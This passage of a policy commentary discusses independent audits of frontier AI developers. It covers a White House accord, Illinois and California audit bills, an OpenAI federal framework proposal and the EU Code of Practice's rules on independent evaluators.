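Both companies have linked their arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Accord commits its signatories to independent outside auditors. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". It didn't mention Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge.

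The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a penalty. Assessing "safety controls" is also a narrower task than judging how much risk remains. An auditor could confirm that a company has working monitors and a named manager responsible for them without asking whether the model is too dangerous to use.

State law could make the promise legally binding. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI has announced its support for two California bills, describing AB 1405 as concerning standards for AI auditors and SB 813 as concerning the overall infrastructure for independent safety assessments.

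The Illinois and Californian measures depend on each other. If a state requires audits but sets no standards for auditors, a company can comply by hiring a friendly firm to complete a checklist. Good auditors may find little demand from developers if a state sets standards but doesn't require audits.

A yearly audit would suit some claims much better than others. A company's security team, board oversight and procedure for handling alerts may change slowly enough for an annual check to be worthwhile. The models change much faster, so an auditor who came once a year could miss several of them unless the law or the company also required a review at each major release.

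According to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would write state measures into national law, including SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The commentary criticises the plan for presenting its requirements as a list when some of them, including third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that the plan doesn't state. This seems right, because even if Congress set a date for the first audit, someone would have to decide beforehand who is qualified to audit, what standards to apply and how auditors may handle secrets.

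The European Union has gone further in involving outsiders. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must test their models for systemic risk and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The two main exceptions to independent evaluation are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not retaliate against those who test it and publish in good faith.

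The second exception makes the supply of auditors important. As long as few organisations are qualified, a company may be unable to find an auditor despite trying, and a company that didn't look very hard could claim the same. The duty also concerns tests of the model, so it doesn't by itself require an outside check of whether the monitors cover all traffic or whether staff answer the alerts.

In Europe, the European Commission has the power to evaluate models. It can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf and can request technical access, including to source code. A company can't lawfully refuse access to an expert appointed this way, a guarantee that no embedded evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has.
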